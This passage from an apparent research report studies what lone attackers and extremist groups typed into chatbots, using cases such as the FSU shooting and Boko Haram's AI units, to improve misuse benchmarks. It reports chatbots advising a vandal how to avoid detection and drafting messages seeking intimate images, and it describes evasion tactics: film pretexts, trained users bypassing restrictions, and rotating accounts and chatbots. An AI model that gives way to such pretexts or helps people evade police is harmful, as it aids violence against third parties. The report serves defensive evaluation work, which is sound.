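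Dhiren Barot, an al-Qaeda member in Britain, spent months reading scientific articles, library books and manuals, and ordinary publications like these appear to have been his main sources. Stenersen concludes that a capable and patient person doesn't need jihadist forums. In her view, the forums are most useful to less dedicated people, who can ask questions there instead of doing extensive research.

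### A bomb-making course and its pupils

Stenersen examined one attempt to teach such people, a beginners' course on explosives that a user of the jihadist forum Shumukh al-Islam started in April 2011. Its title was a novice's question about where to start. Over the next month the user posted ten lessons, set homework and answered questions, at first on behalf of a more senior instructor whom the pupils called "Professor". Then he disappeared, and the course ended.

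By that time the thread had 324 replies, including his own. Of the 58 members who had posted, nine had written more than ten comments each and six had taken the exam. The thread eventually had over 19,000 views, so most visits probably came from people who only read. Stenersen could read only the public discussion, but pupils also sent the instructor private messages. If they used those messages for questions that might incriminate them, the public posts would make pupils' questions look less specific than they were.

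She doesn't sort the pupils' questions by type, and Gill and colleagues don't record exactly what offenders looked up. The four types below come from individual cases across several crimes, so we don't know how common each one is.

**Choosing a method.** Stenersen thinks not knowing where to start was a major hurdle for most hobbyist bomb-makers. Others started with an unworkable idea. In 2001 José Padilla, an American member of al-Qaeda, suggested to one of its leaders that he build a nuclear bomb from instructions he had found online. The leader told him to carry out a conventional attack instead, and another senior member designed the plan. Padilla needed advice on what he was capable of doing, which a recipe couldn't give him.

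**Replacing a missing item.** Someone who lacks something their plan requires may ask what could replace it. The clearest cases are in the forums Tseng and colleagues studied, where some posters explained which kind of access to a partner's device they lacked and asked what they could do with the access they had. The evidence for terrorism is thin. The one in ten offenders who used online resources to get past an obstacle may have asked questions like this, but Gill and colleagues don't break that figure down.

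**Questions about why something failed** tend to include more detail, because the asker has to describe what he has already tried. Some posters in Tseng and colleagues' study had been checking a partner's phone bills and noticed that fewer messages were appearing on them. They guessed the reason and asked the forum for another way to check. In the HackForums threads that Yuan and colleagues collected, discussion of one malware program briefly increased after a new version came out and users had trouble setting it up.

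**Checking whether a source can be trusted.** In 2004 and 2005, three men in Ohio were looking for military training before joining the fighting in Iraq. They downloaded manuals and videos but couldn't judge them. One wanted to train recruits with a video that Stenersen considers too advanced for beginners. The group asked a former soldier for help, but he was working undercover for the FBI. Members of jihadist forums were wary of such infiltrators, so Stenersen takes the pupils' respect for the "Professor" and the administrators' approval of his course as signs that the course was genuine.

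### From the search box to the chatbot

Forum posters often explain their situation so that strangers will sympathise and give advice that fits it, while people using a search engine have no reason to. A chatbot has a text box like a search engine but replies like a person on a forum, so users could bring habits from either. They might type a few bare words or tell the whole story, and only records of what people have typed into chatbots can show which is more common.

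Offenders will probably be less blunt with chatbots than they were in Tor searches. Tor users were anonymous and had to use words that appeared on the sites they wanted. A chatbot user often has an account with a company that can read the conversation, and the chatbot can understand a vague description. Some people will still be blunt because they don't think anyone is watching or don't believe they are doing anything wrong, as seems to have been true of many people who spied on their partners.

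A benchmark should use coded words sparingly, and mainly for crimes in which buyers and sellers use them. Yuan and colleagues counted about 25 new terms a month on HackForums, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. A benchmark can use slang and misspellings more freely, because many people write that way whoever they are talking to. Requests that are all tidy, correctly spelled sentences probably don't sound much like a beginner on HackForums.

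A novice's gaps in knowledge should carry over best to chatbots, because they don't depend on whom he asks. He can only name an exact technique in a request if he has already chosen one. Padilla hadn't made a sensible choice, and the explosives course was for people who didn't know where to begin. A test that starts with an exact technique leaves out the earlier stage, when such people may need the most help and their questions may look least alarming.

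Like the forum instructor, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions. It can do so at any hour, and it won't disappear after a month. But it can't give hands-on practice, which may be one reason AI models made no clear difference to novices in the 2026 laboratory trial.

In the partner-surveillance threads, much of the harm came from replies that offered more than the poster had asked for. A chatbot could do the same if someone asked for advice about a suspected affair and it suggested ways to monitor the partner. A benchmark of only harmful requests would miss this, because the user's first message is not a harmful request.

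## What have lone attackers typed into chatbots?

Some attackers typed short, practical questions into a chatbot, as they would into a search engine. Others told it about their lives for months, as people do on forums. The fullest public record, more than 13,000 messages between ChatGPT and a student named Phoenix Ikner, contains both kinds. Florida Phoenix, a news site, obtained the messages from the state attorney's office. Prosecutors accuse Ikner of killing two people and wounding several others at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025.

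In most other cases, the public has only a few sentences from a police officer or a prosecutor. The table covers seven of the best-documented cases. They are not a representative sample, because the selection effects that distort court files apply here too.

| Case | What the person asked about | Purpose given to the chatbot | How long it lasted | When | What else the person used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
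| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | Explosives, ammunition, where to buy things, an anonymous phone | None reported | About an hour | Five days before | Not public |
| FSU shooting, April 2025 | Loneliness, news coverage, prison, guns, when a building was busy | None reported | Over a year of general use, then nearly two and a half hours on the day | Until three minutes before | Not public |
| Palm Springs bombing, May 2025 | Explosives | Not public | Not public | Nearly four months before | Online forums, an alleged accomplice, experiments |
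| Pirkkala stabbing, May 2025 | Anatomy, earlier attacks, police procedures, hiding evidence, manifestos | Not public | Nearly four months | Before | Not public |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Scenarios involving gun violence (first account); not public (second account) | Not public | Not public | About eight months before (first account) | Violent and extremist material online |
| Acton killings, August 2026 | Stories and "what if" questions about a family being killed | Fiction, according to prosecutors | Not public | Before | The internet |
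| Missouri vandalism, 2025 | Chances of arrest, whether police could trace him | True: he admitted the damage | About an hour | About ten minutes after | None reported |

Some of these entries are still allegations. No court has tried the FSU or Acton cases. WTXL, a Tallahassee television station, reports that Ikner's trial will begin in June 2027. The Palm Springs details come from a criminal complaint against the alleged accomplice. The attackers in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge died, so neither will face a criminal trial that could test what police and OpenAI have said about their chats.

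### Practical questions with no reason given

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven bystanders. He had questioned ChatGPT on 27 December, the day before he rented the truck, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Tom's Hardware describes a long list of questions he typed within about an hour.

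CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* and Fortune (2025) together mention six topics Livelsberger asked ChatGPT about. Three concerned explosives or ammunition. The others were where to buy fireworks, whether they were legal in Arizona, and how to buy a phone without giving identifying information. Many people ask about fireworks in the week before New Year. In his notes, Livelsberger called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country, but nothing public suggests he told ChatGPT about it.

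OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given the attacker publicly available information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities (Mother Jones, 2026). If the same replies contained both the information and the warnings, they were close to hedged compliance.

Ikner's questions on the day of the FSU shooting were even shorter. At 9:27 a.m. he asked what it takes for a shooting to get into the news, then asked the same about a shooting at FSU. Over the next two hours or so he asked about guns and about when the student union was busiest. His last question, a basic one about operating a shotgun, came at 11:54, three minutes before the shooting began. Florida Phoenix found that ChatGPT answered the gun questions without asking about the context. It did once ask what he planned to use the ammunition for, but only so that it could recommend something suitable.

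Harmless people could ask nearly all of these questions. A new gun owner needs to know how a gun works, and a student might ask when the union is busy to avoid the lunch queue. Even the question about a shooting at FSU could have come from a journalism student. Reading the whole morning's messages in order would give someone much more reason to worry than reading any one of them. A benchmark that turned each message into a separate prompt would therefore lose most of the evidence that the user was dangerous.

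OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage harm, according to PBS. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has also asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting.

The information was easy to find, though a chatbot may have been quicker than a manual for someone with three minutes left. It isn't clear that the chatbot's final answer made any difference, because Ikner's last question was about a shotgun and, in PBS's account, the gunman was firing a handgun.

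Prosecutors have made public only a technical request in the Palm Springs case. Guy Bartkus died in May 2025 when he detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an unnamed AI chat application showing that Bartkus had researched explosives in January. Three days later, his alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, came to stay with him for two weeks. Prosecutors say that Park had already sent him chemicals and that the two men ran experiments in Bartkus's room and garage.

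If the allegations are true, Bartkus was therefore not acting entirely alone. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that he and Park had met in fringe online forums. He had a partner, materials and months of practice as well as the chatbot, which fits Kenney's argument that written instructions don't replace hands-on experience. Nobody outside the investigation can say how much the chatbot added. Prosecutors wrote the complaint to show that Park had supplied a bomber, so they had little reason to quote anything else that Bartkus typed.

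At least one person did state a violent purpose openly. Radhakrishnan's *Florida teen’s ChatGPT search 'How do I kill my friend'* reports that police arrested a 13-year-old who had used his school laptop to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. Monitoring software had flagged the question, and such software is much more likely to catch a blunt question than one about a building's opening hours. The arrest doesn't show that he had a plan, since he may have been joking.

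### Months of everyday talk

Very little of Ikner's log is about guns. Almost every day he asked ChatGPT about things like homework, haircuts, weight loss and relationships. He uploaded pictures of himself and asked whether he was ugly. He had expressed suicidal thoughts since March 2024, and on the night before the shooting he wrote that God had given up on him. He also asked about far-right ideas and alternative history, and at least three times about the Oklahoma City bomber, Timothy McVeigh.

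Prosecutors have entered more than 200 AI messages into evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). That is about 1.5% of the 13,000 messages. A test built from the evidence alone would contain a much higher share of messages relevant to the case than ChatGPT received from Ikner, who mostly came across as a lonely student asking about clothes and girls.

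The suspect in the Florida State University (FSU) shooting also sent emotional and practical messages close together. On the morning of the shooting, he wrote about self-worth, disrespect and suicide, then asked about firearms and the media, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes a conversation in which he was upset about a failed attempt to date someone and wrote that everybody saw him as "a bug". ChatGPT tried to console him, and he then asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. When a suicidal user suddenly asks about shootings, the combination is a warning sign that either message alone would not be.

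Sometimes the important fact came up months before the request. In September 2024 Ikner told ChatGPT that he was talking online to a 15-year-old girl and asked whether this was legal. ChatGPT told him it wasn't. In March 2025 he asked for help getting intimate pictures from a long-distance girlfriend, without mentioning her age, and ChatGPT drafted messages for him. Florida Phoenix suggests that the model had lost track of her age or treated the two mentions as different girls. A test of this failure would need to include an earlier conversation as well as the final request.

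The Pirkkala attacker also used a chatbot for months, but only the topics of his searches are public. In May 2025, the 16-year-old boy wounded three 14-year-old girls with a knife at a school in the Finnish town. A court convicted him of attempted murder but did not sentence him, because a psychiatric evaluation had found that he was not criminally responsible. He had used ChatGPT for nearly four months, according to Mother Jones, which cites CNN's reading of court documents. Police found that he had made hundreds of AI searches before the attack, according to Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. He had looked up anatomy and injuries, as well as mass killings, school shootings, police procedures, concealing evidence, manifestos and how to commit crimes. The number of searches on each topic is not public, so the share that was technical is unknown.

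In his manifesto, a second source, the boy wrote that he had prepared for six months and had used ChatGPT. *Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) analyses the one-page text and considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the chatbot structured its ten-point plan, and adds that some of the philosophy may have come from the model rather than from him. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* states as fact that he spent months refining the manifesto and the plan with a chatbot. Solea's account is safer because no published log shows which parts he wrote and which the chatbot wrote.

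The Finnish boy and Ikner both seem to have cared about public attention. The court found that the boy wanted to kill his victims and become famous for it, MTV Uutiset reports, and he had looked up manifestos. Ikner asked several questions about news coverage. A benchmark that covers only weapons and methods would miss requests like these, although answering them could encourage someone who wants fame.

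In other cases, people seem to have used chatbots mainly to talk about a grievance. A Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening 11 women had treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend" and used it to justify his views, according to court documents cited by Mother Jones. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT, according to a lawsuit, encouraged his belief that she had tried to poison him. Another lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini sent a Florida man on delusional missions, including an armed trip on which he nearly carried out an attack near Miami's airport. If these claims are true, the danger came largely from the model agreeing with the user, and counting harmful instructions would not measure it.

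Emotional and technical requests sometimes overlap. Mother Jones interviewed five specialists who assess threats of violence. One, with psychiatric expertise, described half a dozen recent cases in which insecure people got technical information from a chatbot and "a feeling of power" from having it. He said most of his cases involved threats to workplaces, none of which appear in the table. Another specialist, Andrea Ringrose, who works in Vancouver, said such users look for validation and can put together a plan in minutes that they couldn't have made themselves. Her claim of uplift is based on confidential cases that can't be checked.

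Technical instruction is a small part of the FSU record, about half of the topics reported from Las Vegas, and everything that is public from Palm Springs. The proportion depends heavily on how much of the log is public. When only a prosecutor's summary is available, the attacker often seems to have asked about little except weapons.

Incident databases don't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026) gathers 13 reports on the Pirkkala stabbing and points to a similar case, an October 2024 knife attack on three small children in Zürich that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT. But the database's automatic classifier filed the Pirkkala stabbing under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, so a tester who counted cases by that label would count it as the wrong crime.

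### Fiction in the Acton case

In August 2026 police found a woman and her 14-year-old son dead at their home in Acton, Massachusetts. Prosecutors charged her other son, 17, with their murder. According to CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026), District Attorney Marian Ryan said the teenager had used the internet and ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the killing of his family. She compared the stories to Gothic novels and said he had created characters and asked what would happen in different scenarios. The court record so far contains a not-guilty plea and an order for a mental health evaluation, and nobody has published the chats.

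He may have used fiction as a pretext to get information he thought ChatGPT would otherwise refuse to give him, or he may have wanted the story itself, as a rehearsal that let him imagine the killings. A pretext would be more likely if the log showed that he had asked openly first and switched to fiction after a refusal, or that he kept asking for practical details the plot didn't need. A rehearsal would be more likely if the characters resembled his family and he kept going back to the same scenes without asking anything practical.

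Ryan's description fits a rehearsal somewhat better than a pretext. She mentioned characters and plots, but didn't mention a refusal or a request for a method. This is weak evidence, though, because she was speaking to reporters the day after police found the bodies, and "theoretical ideas" could include practical questions. He could have started with a fantasy and later noticed that the story got him answers. Or the stories may have been neither a pretext nor a rehearsal. Many teenagers write violent fiction, and his may seem more significant because investigators read it after two people had died.

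Ikner's question about how the country would react to a shooting was also hypothetical. If the charges are true, it hid his plan, but he didn't need to hide anything to get an answer, because ChatGPT would have described the likely news coverage to anyone. He may have been mentally rehearsing the aftermath rather than using the hypothetical as a pretext.

A grader should treat fiction used as a pretext differently from fiction used as rehearsal. With a pretext, the grader can check whether the story contains information that would work in real life. A rehearsal may contain none, so a standard rubric would mark every reply as harmless even if the model had spent weeks helping a boy imagine killing his family. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that users may discuss violence in fictional, historical, political, personal or dangerous ways, and that the company trains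 ChatGPT to tell these apart. In a case like Acton, a conversation could be fictional, personal and dangerous at once.

### The two Tumbler Ridge accounts

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Mother Jones reports that the company's automated system had flagged extensive descriptions of scenarios involving gun violence, and that staff had debated whether to tell the police.

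O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After an automated system detected the account in June 2025, human reviewers considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it, because the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules.

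Van Rootselaar also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who come back, but WTOP (2026) reports that she somehow evaded it. The company found the second account only after police released her name, and then shared it with the police. OpenAI has promised to improve this detection and to review the thresholds its automated systems use.

Neither the date she opened the second account nor what she typed there is public. Security Management writes that the account let her keep talking to the chatbot in the lead-up to the attack, but Mother Jones reports that its use remains unclear. None of the June 2025 messages are public either, so outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios were stories, fantasies or plans, or whether ChatGPT answered them. Canadian police have confirmed that they are reviewing her devices and online activity, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm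 police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The family of a badly wounded child has sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a trusted confidant and gave the shooter "information, guidance, and assistance", and that the company specifically knew she was planning a mass casualty event. O'Leary's letter contradicts the last claim, at least for the first account. OpenAI is describing its own conduct after a disaster and the family is suing for damages, so both have a stake in how people interpret messages that nobody else has seen.

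O'Leary said OpenAI loosened its referral criteria because someone may be close to violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. A test in which every simulated attacker names all three would be easier than the decision OpenAI's reviewers faced. But a system that reacts to much vaguer signs will also flag many people who are angry or writing crime stories. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms".

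### Asking for advice afterwards

Tech Times' *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) describes a 20-year-old Missouri student who turned to ChatGPT only after committing a crime. In 2025 he left a party drunk and damaged 17 parked cars. About ten minutes after leaving the scene, he began an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT. He admitted what he had done, asked how likely he was to be arrested and whether the police could trace him, and mentioned at around 4:30 a.m. that he was home eating mozzarella sticks.

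He gave no pretext and left little out. ChatGPT told him that what he had done was serious, then advised him on "damage control", mostly to keep quiet and avoid drawing attention to himself. This is a real example of hedged compliance, because ChatGPT reproached him but did not refuse to help. He later gave the police his phone and password, and they found the chat. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation.

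Police records at first described ChatGPT's replies as tips about the possible outcome of getting caught. The 30-page log shows that it also repeatedly advised the user on how to avoid being caught. In most other cases, the public has only a similar summary, which could be just as incomplete.

The replies would also be hard to grade. ChatGPT told him that he didn't have to explain himself to the police, which is ordinary legal information, but it also advised him to avoid leaving a trail, which is help with escaping detection. A single grade for the whole reply would either penalise the model for telling a suspect about his rights or overlook the help with escaping detection.

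People also ask about a crime's consequences before it happens. The Pirkkala attacker looked up how to conceal evidence, and Ikner asked what had happened to other mass shooters and whether most school shooters are convicted. A benchmark should include questions asked before and after a crime and make clear which are which, since a model can still help prevent a crime that hasn't happened.

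## How do organised extremist groups question AI systems?

Lone attackers type their own questions, but in an armed group, the person at the keyboard may be asking on behalf of someone who has never used a chatbot. Most of the evidence for this comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria with two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

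Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, interviewed former members of both factions for *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published in July 2026. The title quotes a former commander. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. The interviewees said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust, even though she had worked on the case for almost a decade.

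### Which years the interviews describe

Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, says they took place over the year before the report came out. The last two accounts are consistent, and both quote Juelich speaking to the newspaper. Small Wars Journal probably confused the date of the interviews with the period the interviewees described.

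Former ISWAP members told Juelich about training sessions between 2023 and 2025, and Chow reports that the group used chatbots throughout 2024 and as recently as mid-2025. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* dates most of the use to 2024. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, adds that the interviewees included commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Any account of later use must come from people who left after them or be secondhand. The study is therefore mainly evidence about the chatbots of 2024, as people remembered them a year or two later.

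### From the fighter to the keyboard

Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots. According to HSToday, they passed their questions up to a commander or a special AI unit. A trained user put the question to a chatbot, and the unit turned the reply into advice and sent it back down. Both factions had such units, which also trained commanders and managed the accounts.

ASIS says a unit has five to 20 people. In Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report, a former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room. The units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Some of these specialists questioned the chatbot directly instead of using the relay. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and went back to the chatbot whenever they ran into a problem.

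An invented example shows how the relay changes a request. A fighter tells his commander that his truck keeps stopping on long drives. The man at the laptop, a former mechanic, types in the truck's make, its load and the outside temperature, and asks why it might be overheating. He has no reason to mention who rides in the back. The chatbot receives a competent question that doesn't reflect how the fighter talks or how little he knows about engines. If the reply asks whether the truck is leaking coolant, someone has to go and look, so the next message may come hours later.

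A novice's gaps in knowledge should show in his questions when he types them himself, as many lone attackers presumably did. They may not show when an engineer types for him, because the engineer can supply the right terms and leave out details that would give the novice away. The engineer can also get the question wrong, because he has it second-hand.

When fighters relay their questions through one typist, the account also mixes many people's needs. A unit's history might show truck repairs next to rifle maintenance and supply problems, in whatever order the fighters sent them. Sessions are a poor way to group these requests, because one typist serves many aims and several typists on different accounts may serve the same one. Most longer misuse tests simulate a single offender with a single plan, so testers would have to simulate a go-between to represent a group like this.

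### Training and shared accounts

Outsiders taught ISWAP members to use chatbots. In a workshop that Chow describes, dozens of members sat around a big screen while trainers they called "the white guys" coached them. The trainers were probably part of the Islamic State network. The laptops came with encryption software and virtual private networks, which hide where a user is connecting from. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory, according to HSToday. Some training took place online. JAS members said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

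After the lessons, contacts outside Nigeria still helped the units manage accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. If a chatbot refused a request, a user could ask the trainers for advice, try a different chatbot or move to another account. Interviewees also said the trainers had taught selected users how to get around safeguards. One former commander told Juelich that "boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions".

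A group that can try several chatbots is more likely to get an answer than a single model's compliance rate would suggest. If each of the six chatbots refused a certain kind of request 90% of the time, and their refusals were independent, the chance that at least one would answer is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, because companies train their models to refuse many of the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above the 10% compliance rate that each company would record. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich told the Washington Examiner about safeguards.

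The training may also have made requests more alike, because fifty people who learn from the same trainer will probably pick up that trainer's phrasing. If so, a tester who studied ISWAP's requests would learn more about how a few instructors write than about how jihadists in general write.

According to a passage of the report that ASIS quotes, similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" because Islamic State spreads technical skills across its provinces. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) likewise calls Boko Haram just the start. This inference is reasonable given how Islamic State works, but the interviews cover only one movement in one region.

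### Practical problems and reviews

The best-documented request was for help jumping motorcycles. Defensive trenches had stopped ISWAP fighters who attacked a Nigerian military base on motorcycles. A former commander told Juelich, in a passage that Arise TV quotes, that the fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and used AI to learn how to do it. They told the chatbot which motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and it gave them steps to follow. Their mechanics altered the motorcycles, and the fighters practised.

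According to the commander, the question described the group's own equipment and gave the size of the obstacle. Neither detail is a triggering cue, and a stunt rider could have sent almost the same message. Even a careful grader would struggle to call the reply harmful without knowing who had asked. The details also made the question unlike a typical benchmark request, which asks for a general method and leaves out what the person has to work with.

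AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) records that 18 fighters reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump, after which an assault crossed the trenches. Another former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" while AI "gives you accuracy", but this group lost more men in practice than it trained, even with the chatbot's answer. Kenney's distinction between written instructions and practical know-how seems to apply to chatbots as well.

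The database's editors provisionally date the assault to 25 November 2024, because a news report from that time describes motorcyclists crossing trenches at the town of Kukawa. The report is about the military's defeat of the attackers and doesn't mention AI. If it describes the same attack, it supports the commander's account of the jump but not of the chatbot's part in it.

Members made other requests at every stage of an operation. Before attacks, according to HSToday, they asked chatbots to identify captured military equipment, help with faulty weapons and improve explosive devices. During operations, they asked how to adjust their tactics. ASIS also reports questions about vehicle repair, logistics and maintaining stolen specialised firearms. Only some of these questions would be dangerous if anyone else asked them.

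After an attack, Boko Haram members asked AI what had gone wrong and how to improve. One former fighter said that the group had sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and that AI had helped it learn that sending 20 was sometimes better. He recalled the lesson but not the question, which may have described the failed attack or asked in general terms when small units do better than large ones. An officer cadet or a player of war games might also ask the general version. The Missouri student who damaged parked cars asked for advice afterwards because he feared arrest, but Boko Haram's reviews were preparation for the next attack. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that refusing to answer questions about a past crime prevents nothing.

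Some former members were open to using weapons that cause mass casualties, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that public discussion focuses on chemical and biological catastrophes and leaves out what she calls the "operational middle ground". Misuse tests that focus mostly on exotic weapons would miss most of the requests her interviewees described.

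### Blunt questions and disguised ones

In ADF Magazine, former members give two quite different accounts of how the group phrased its dangerous requests. One told Juelich that you type or say a question, such as how to build a bomb, and the AI gives you a detailed answer. Another explained how users got past restrictions: "They say they need it for a movie or something like that."

The first speaker says "you" and is explaining to a researcher what a chatbot does, so he may have picked the bomb question because it makes the point quickly. The second says "they" and is describing other people's habits. Neither was repeating a message he remembered typing, and both remarks may also be translations. The remarks are good evidence of what the group wanted and that some users gave a pretext, but their wording comes from conversation with Juelich, so it would be a poor model for benchmark prompts.

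Both descriptions could still be accurate. Users may have asked bluntly first and invented a film after a refusal, or untrained members may have been blunt while trained ones were careful. Some chatbots may have answered blunt questions in 2024, making a story unnecessary. The interviews don't show which of these happened most often, and 27 people's recollections couldn't give a reliable percentage.

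Much of what the group asked required neither stating a harmful purpose nor disguising it. For example, someone can ask about an overheating truck without pretending the question is for a film. If the commander's summary of the motorcycle question is complete, he left out the purpose with no disadvantage. Tests based on the two quoted remarks would include only open requests and pretexts, and would omit these ordinary questions.

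The first speaker also mentioned using his voice. People who speak to a chatbot may ramble, correct themselves or use words they would never write, and a test made of typed prompts does not include any of these speech patterns.

### Channels that share prompts

Extremists who belong to no formal unit can get some of the same help from each other online. The German broadcaster DW quotes a June 2026 analysis by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats. They write that supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups regularly discussed AI in messaging channels, some devoted to the subject. Members shared "AI prompts and conversation links", worked together on ways to get the replies they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

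Each of these habits makes a request less informative about the person who sent it. The wording of a shared prompt reflects the skill of whoever wrote it. A beginner can send an expert's request without understanding it, although his follow-up questions may reveal his inexperience. A company may also receive the same text from many accounts, as happened with the ready-made prompt in WildChat, so a tester should count it only once as an example of how extremists write.

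When someone shares a link to a conversation, other people can read the answer without asking for it, so the company's records of prompts would show one request however many people read the reply. Partner-surveillance forums and the jihadist explosives course had far more readers than writers, and the same could be true of shared chats. When people share a subscription, several people's questions appear under one name instead.

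According to the Dominican Republic Post, Tech Against Terrorism's researchers infiltrated a pro-Islamic State technical forum where members taught one another to use AI and get around its restrictions. Supporters on a different pro-Islamic State server, TechHaven, used AI to translate propaganda, according to GNET. In April 2025, a media group shared a guide there to AI tools and their risks to users' security and privacy. Supporters who read such warnings may well be more guarded with a company's chatbot than the lone attackers who told ChatGPT about their lives.

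People in these channels are mostly supporters, and many will never plan an attack. The prompts they share can also differ from the ones they use. A prompt may circulate because it works, because it is funny or because someone wants to impress the others.

### How far have terrorists adopted AI?

Before Juelich's study, many researchers thought jihadists were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda. GNET noted that even the best-known propaganda experiments, such as an AI-generated newsreader that an Islamic State branch used in 2024, had not become standard practice. It had also seen no clear sign of new abilities in publicly reported attacks.

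Extremist groups will probably be cautious about adopting AI. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Simple methods are dependable, and a group with little money has to weigh a complex AI system against weapons it already knows how to use. Few of these groups' members are elite scientists or engineers.

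These arguments apply better to AI-guided weapons than to chatbots. A chatbot subscription costs little, and a group can keep its guns and bombs and ask the chatbot how to maintain them, which is roughly what Boko Haram did. Its members weren't replacing proven methods, so a preference for such methods is no reason to doubt their accounts.

Other cases suggest that Boko Haram is not the only extremist group using AI systems. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the November 2025 explosion in Delhi. Small Wars Journal cites research by Broekaert and Webber, which found that the number of documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly during 2025. Part of that rise may be due to police and reporters looking harder for AI use, and to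 more people in general using chatbots.

Extremist groups could adopt AI widely and still get little uplift from it. For example, a group might consult a chatbot every day and get only faster answers. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that terrorists mostly use AI for "operational assistance", such as surveillance, choosing targets and basic guidance on bombs. She considers this unsophisticated but important, because it removes obstacles that have made attacks difficult.

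In a passage that ASIS quotes, Juelich's report goes somewhat further, arguing that improvements in recruitment, intelligence, supply and communication reinforce one another and together allowed complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". That is hard to reconcile with HSToday's summary, which says the study doesn't claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The interviews can support only HSToday's more modest version.

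Juelich didn't measure uplift, and interviews are a poor way to measure it. Former members said that their explosives became more powerful and their attacks better coordinated after they started using AI. But Islamic State's trainers were visiting during the same years, and she believes that AI skills spread through the same channels as knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics. A former fighter may credit the chatbot for a bigger explosion when the bomb-maker had learned from a trainer instead. Separating the two effects would require a comparable unit that had the trainers but no chatbot.

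The interviewees may also have had reasons to distort their accounts. A former member of an armed group might play down his own part by saying what "they" did, or exaggerate how advanced the group was. A researcher who has known the interviewees for a long time and interviewed them repeatedly has some chance of noticing contradictions, but can't recover a prompt they have forgotten. Chat logs from even one of the units would be better evidence of wording than all 57 interviews.

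According to ASIS, AI companies told the New York Times that their models' protections had improved significantly since 2024. Juelich didn't test whether the group's tactics would still work. Tests on newer models, such as Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, can check for refusals, but the group's questions are easier to reproduce than its trainers, spare accounts and choice of six chatbots.

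## What do fraudsters and hackers ask AI systems for?

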